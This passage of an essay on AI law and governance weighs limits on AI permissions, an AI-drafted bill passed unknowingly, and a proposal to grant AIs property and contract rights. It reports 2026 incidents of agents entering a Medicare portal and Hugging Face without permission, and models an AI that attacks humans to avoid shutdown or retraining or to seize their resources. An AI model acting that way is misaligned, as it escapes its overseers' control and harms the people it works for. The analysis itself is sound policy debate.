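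The distinction between ability and power is sound, and it suits regulators well because inspectors can check permissions. But it works only if the limits on an AI's permissions hold. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal and Hugging Face without permission. The incidents show that an AI can sometimes take power that nobody gave it, although these agents were far from superintelligent and people eventually contained the damage.

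One of their predictions was that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassing result comes close to contradicting this, although someone who gives to a good cause may not think of it as acting against their own interests.

The slow spread of technology also offers less protection in lawmaking than in industry. A factory had to remove its steam engine and rearrange its floor to use electricity, but the councillor in Porto Alegre needed only a web browser to draft a bill with AI. The council still had to vote, and it passed the bill without knowing that an AI had written it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everything else, governments have decades to adapt, and ordinary regulation may be enough. Their argument is least reassuring about a superintelligence that a developer uses internally,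 because the developer has no customers to retrain and few outside rules to satisfy.

### Rights as a reason to obey

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the A-corp proposal, would give AI rights so that it has a reason to comply with the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose that advanced AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. These rights would require some form of legal personality, which Chesterman thinks states should not grant at present.

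Their argument comes from game theory. Humans may want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI may want to prevent this. In a simple version with invented numbers, each side can attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

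Trade can change the result if both sides can make enforceable contracts, because each deal makes peace more valuable. Suppose peace is now worth 6 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 5 because the attacker loses its trading partners. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace will then keep it too. Peace still isn't guaranteed, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking as well. But peace is now possible without changing the AI's goals.

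This would answer one of Kolt's doubts about sanctions, because a court could take away an AI's property and contracts, but not the doubt about whether anyone could enforce the judgment. If the AI became so capable that it could take everything humans own at little risk, attacking might be worth 10 to it, and the trade worth 6 would no longer deter it.

Economists might point out that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because the more capable side saves time by leaving some work to the other. However, the benefit need not stay large. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but their work no longer earned enough to pay for their feed. A superintelligence might gain a little by trading with humans and much more by using their land and electricity for itself.

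Rights could also make AI more powerful. Kolt compares these rights to the legal recognition of corporations, which corporations used to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest. If AIs used their property to pay for influence, as A-corps might, they would speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The bargain would also have to be credible, because an AI will hold back for the sake of its rights only if it expects to keep them. A legislature can usually repeal rights that it granted by statute. Constitutional protection would make the promise more credible, but it would also make the rights much harder to withdraw if granting them proved to be a mistake.
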